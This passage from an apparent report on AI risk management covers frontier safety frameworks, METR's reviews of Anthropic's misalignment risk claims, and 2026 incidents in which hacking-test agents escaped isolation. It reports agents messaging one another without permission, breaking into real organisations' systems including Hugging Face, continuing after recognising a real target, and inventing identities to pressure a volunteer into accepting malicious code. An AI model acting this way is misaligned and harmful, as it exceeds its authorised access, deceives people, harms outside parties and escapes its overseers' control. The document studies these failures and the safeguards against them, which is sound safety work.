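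OpenAI then tests the model against scores set in advance. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high one leads to further checks by experts, because doing well in a test doesn't prove that the model could help with a real weapon. OpenAI treats test results as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may find ways to improve its performance. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

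Finally, OpenAI considers the safeguards and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If it isn't, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. Otherwise, OpenAI records why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which lets staff see when they need to reconsider the decision.

OpenAI's framework contains all the main steps of risk management, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The decision about a threshold reflects a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Two careful committees could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results, and an outsider couldn't show that either had broken the rules. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human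 oversight.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It was written for SaferAI, the non-profit behind the estimates of cyber risk described earlier. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages that support the score, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with its grade can find the exact point in dispute.

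The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any company for each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 80%.

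| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who makes decisions | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, so most companies could improve a lot there by copying one another. Analysis and evaluation has the lowest ceiling, since even a company that copied every competitor's best practice would score only 28%. This suggests that part of the problem is a lack of good methods.

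Most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had also revised their frameworks in ways that made commitments weaker or less specific, without a clear justification. For example, a company might replace "we will pause training" with "we may consider pausing training". It could have a good reason, such as discovering that the original threshold measured the wrong thing. But unless it publishes a list of changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

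Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their standard is also demanding, and comes from an earlier proposal by their co-author Siméon Campos and others. A different standard might have produced higher scores.

A more important limitation is that the grades are based on documents. A company could ignore commitments it had published, or take precautions it never wrote down. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a safety case like the Nimrod's might have earned some credit just for existing. Some developers also describe their risk management in voluntary reports to the OECD, which began collecting them in 2025. Companies write these reports themselves, so the reports are also evidence of what companies say they do, and weak evidence of how much harm their risk management prevents.

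### Checking one company's risk assessment

An outside reviewer can go further and assess whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done this several times for Anthropic.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, one of the risks it assesses, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. The argument is structured much like a safety case. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026.

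In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

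The reasons for agreeing matter as much as the agreement. If Anthropic's models pose little risk mainly because they can't do very much, that reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve, and Anthropic will then depend on the safeguards and detection methods that the reviewers trusted less.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed none, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

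METR has also examined the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

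METR had much more access for the November review, but readers could see less of the evidence. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

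### When the tests became the hazard

Developers and outside testers measure how dangerous a model is by giving it hacking challenges. The model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers usually switch off the filters that would stop a customer from doing this, to find out the most the model can do. In 2026, AI agents in several of these tests took actions against real systems.

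The hazard was an agent with strong hacking skills and an instruction to break in. The hazardous situation arose whenever that agent could reach somebody's real computers. Three sets of incidents show different failures:

| Who ran the tests | Had they treated the test as hazardous? | What failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: it tried to isolate the agents from the internet | The isolation, the handling of early signs, and monitoring, which didn't cover these tests | Agents broke into Hugging Face and took some private data |
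| Anthropic and an outside company, Irregular | Partly: they intended to isolate the agents, but a test with fictional targets seemed low-risk | Someone left internet access open by mistake, and nobody checked | In the first three incidents found, agents broke into the systems of three organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes: it had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it | The decision was out of date, and nobody was watching the tests live | Agents tried to deceive real people, but the institute found no resulting harm |

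OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents started leaving messages for one another without permission in May and found a way onto the internet. One team noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, but the security staff who repaired it didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

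OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it publicly. In Leveson's terms, the people in charge of the July response misunderstood the situation because they never received the feedback. OpenAI had barriers, but it had no reliable way to find out that the agents had passed them.

A similar incident may have been an even earlier warning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and that OpenAI failed to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents for weeks.

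Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which a model's instructions said it had no internet access, although it did. The model therefore treated real organisations as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, it got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. One model continued even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer model stopped when the evidence of this became clear, though Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

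These incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The search missed another case from January, which Anthropic found in August and describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

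The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had followed the steps of risk management most closely. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In late July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

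AISI failed more at reviewing the risk than at identifying it. Its decision was probably reasonable at the time, but the model had since changed. The agents acted from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident and Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests. AISI's tests differed because the agents were supposed to have internet access, but the news was still a good reason to revisit the decision.

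### How much harm was there?

Breaking into a computer isn't in itself harm as defined here, but taking personal data would interfere with the right to privacy. OpenAI reports that its agents obtained "limited private data", and Anthropic reports the several hundred rows, but it is unclear from either account whether the data concerned individuals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions in AISI's tests as having "impacted real people and organizations". That is compatible with AISI's finding of no harm, because people spend time dealing with a fake identity even if the deception fails.

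The known harm was therefore small, and most of these events look like near misses, but this was partly due to luck and other people's precautions. Hugging Face stopped one intrusion, and a careful volunteer prevented another attack. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. In a bow-tie diagram, the preventive barriers had failed, and the mitigating barriers were provided by outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test.

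Much of the hazard was visible in advance, so a structured search might have found it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already examined the risks from agents that four large developers used internally. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents and Anthropic monitored many of its own, but both overlooked the same hazard, much as the hospital teams did in the studies described earlier. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

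A natural "what if" question, "What if the task has no solution?", would have covered one contributing cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. These tasks, about 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. Agents that couldn't succeed as intended kept looking for other ways. This doesn't explain every case, because some of AISI's agents behaved the same way when they had all the information they needed.

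### What changed afterwards

OpenAI isolated the model that had caused most of the damage, paused some training and tightened its internal security. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It has also clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These last changes address the failure of May and July most directly.

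Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify before every test that the test environment is isolated, to check that each task is solvable, and to tell the model which systems are off limits. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that the institute could now resume most of its testing.

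Disclosure also prevented further harm, or at least shortened it. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its search on 23 July, and by 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. At least two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. If OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident when its employees first learned of it, Anthropic and AISI might have checked their own tests sooner. OpenAI has since reported separate incidents in tests that outside evaluators ran on its models.

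### Do the safeguards work when companies use them?

The incidents show what happened without certain safeguards. Both companies also ran comparisons that indicate what those safeguards can do.

OpenAI replayed the records through its current monitoring system and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the replay was easier than detecting something new. In another test, OpenAI gave a model the same instructions and surrounding software as the version its customers use. This could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that held in general, an inexpensive safeguard would greatly reduce the hazard. However, testers often leave such safeguards out on purpose.

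Anthropic's experiment concerned an earlier stage, training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and fixed those before using them again. To see what such flaws can do, it deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

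This is some of the best evidence that managing the risk at its source reduces a hazard, because Anthropic changed one thing and compared the results. But Anthropic was testing its own models in simulated conditions. Its public models had also gone through the checks, and some of the models involved in the real incidents were Anthropic's. A reviewer adds a separate barrier to a monitor only if the reviewer takes the monitor's warnings seriously, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer.

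### Risk before release

Most of the frameworks and tests described so far lead up to the decision whether to release a model. The 2026 incidents happened before or outside that decision. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it as part of risk management, but nobody was adequately managing the risk that the test itself created. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left safeguards off to estimate the model's full hacking ability.

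AISI drew a similar conclusion in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. It wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several risk management practices, especially with risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI plans to work with developers on better technical practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements. In November, a committee of British MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and on the use of models inside companies among the gaps in regulation.

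One objection is that tighter controls make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands, and a developer could then release it with too few safeguards. This is a real drawback, and it is why AISI had allowed access. But it seems a better reason to monitor tests closely than to leave them open, since live monitoring can stop an agent without changing what it can try.

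Researchers could measure whether the new precautions work, at least against events as common as the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If AISI repeated the 43 runs with its new controls and saw none, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 7% on their rate. The runs would have to be independent, which they weren't in July, because some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI would also have to repeat the test for each new model. Even then, it would learn almost nothing about rare catastrophes from 43 clean runs.
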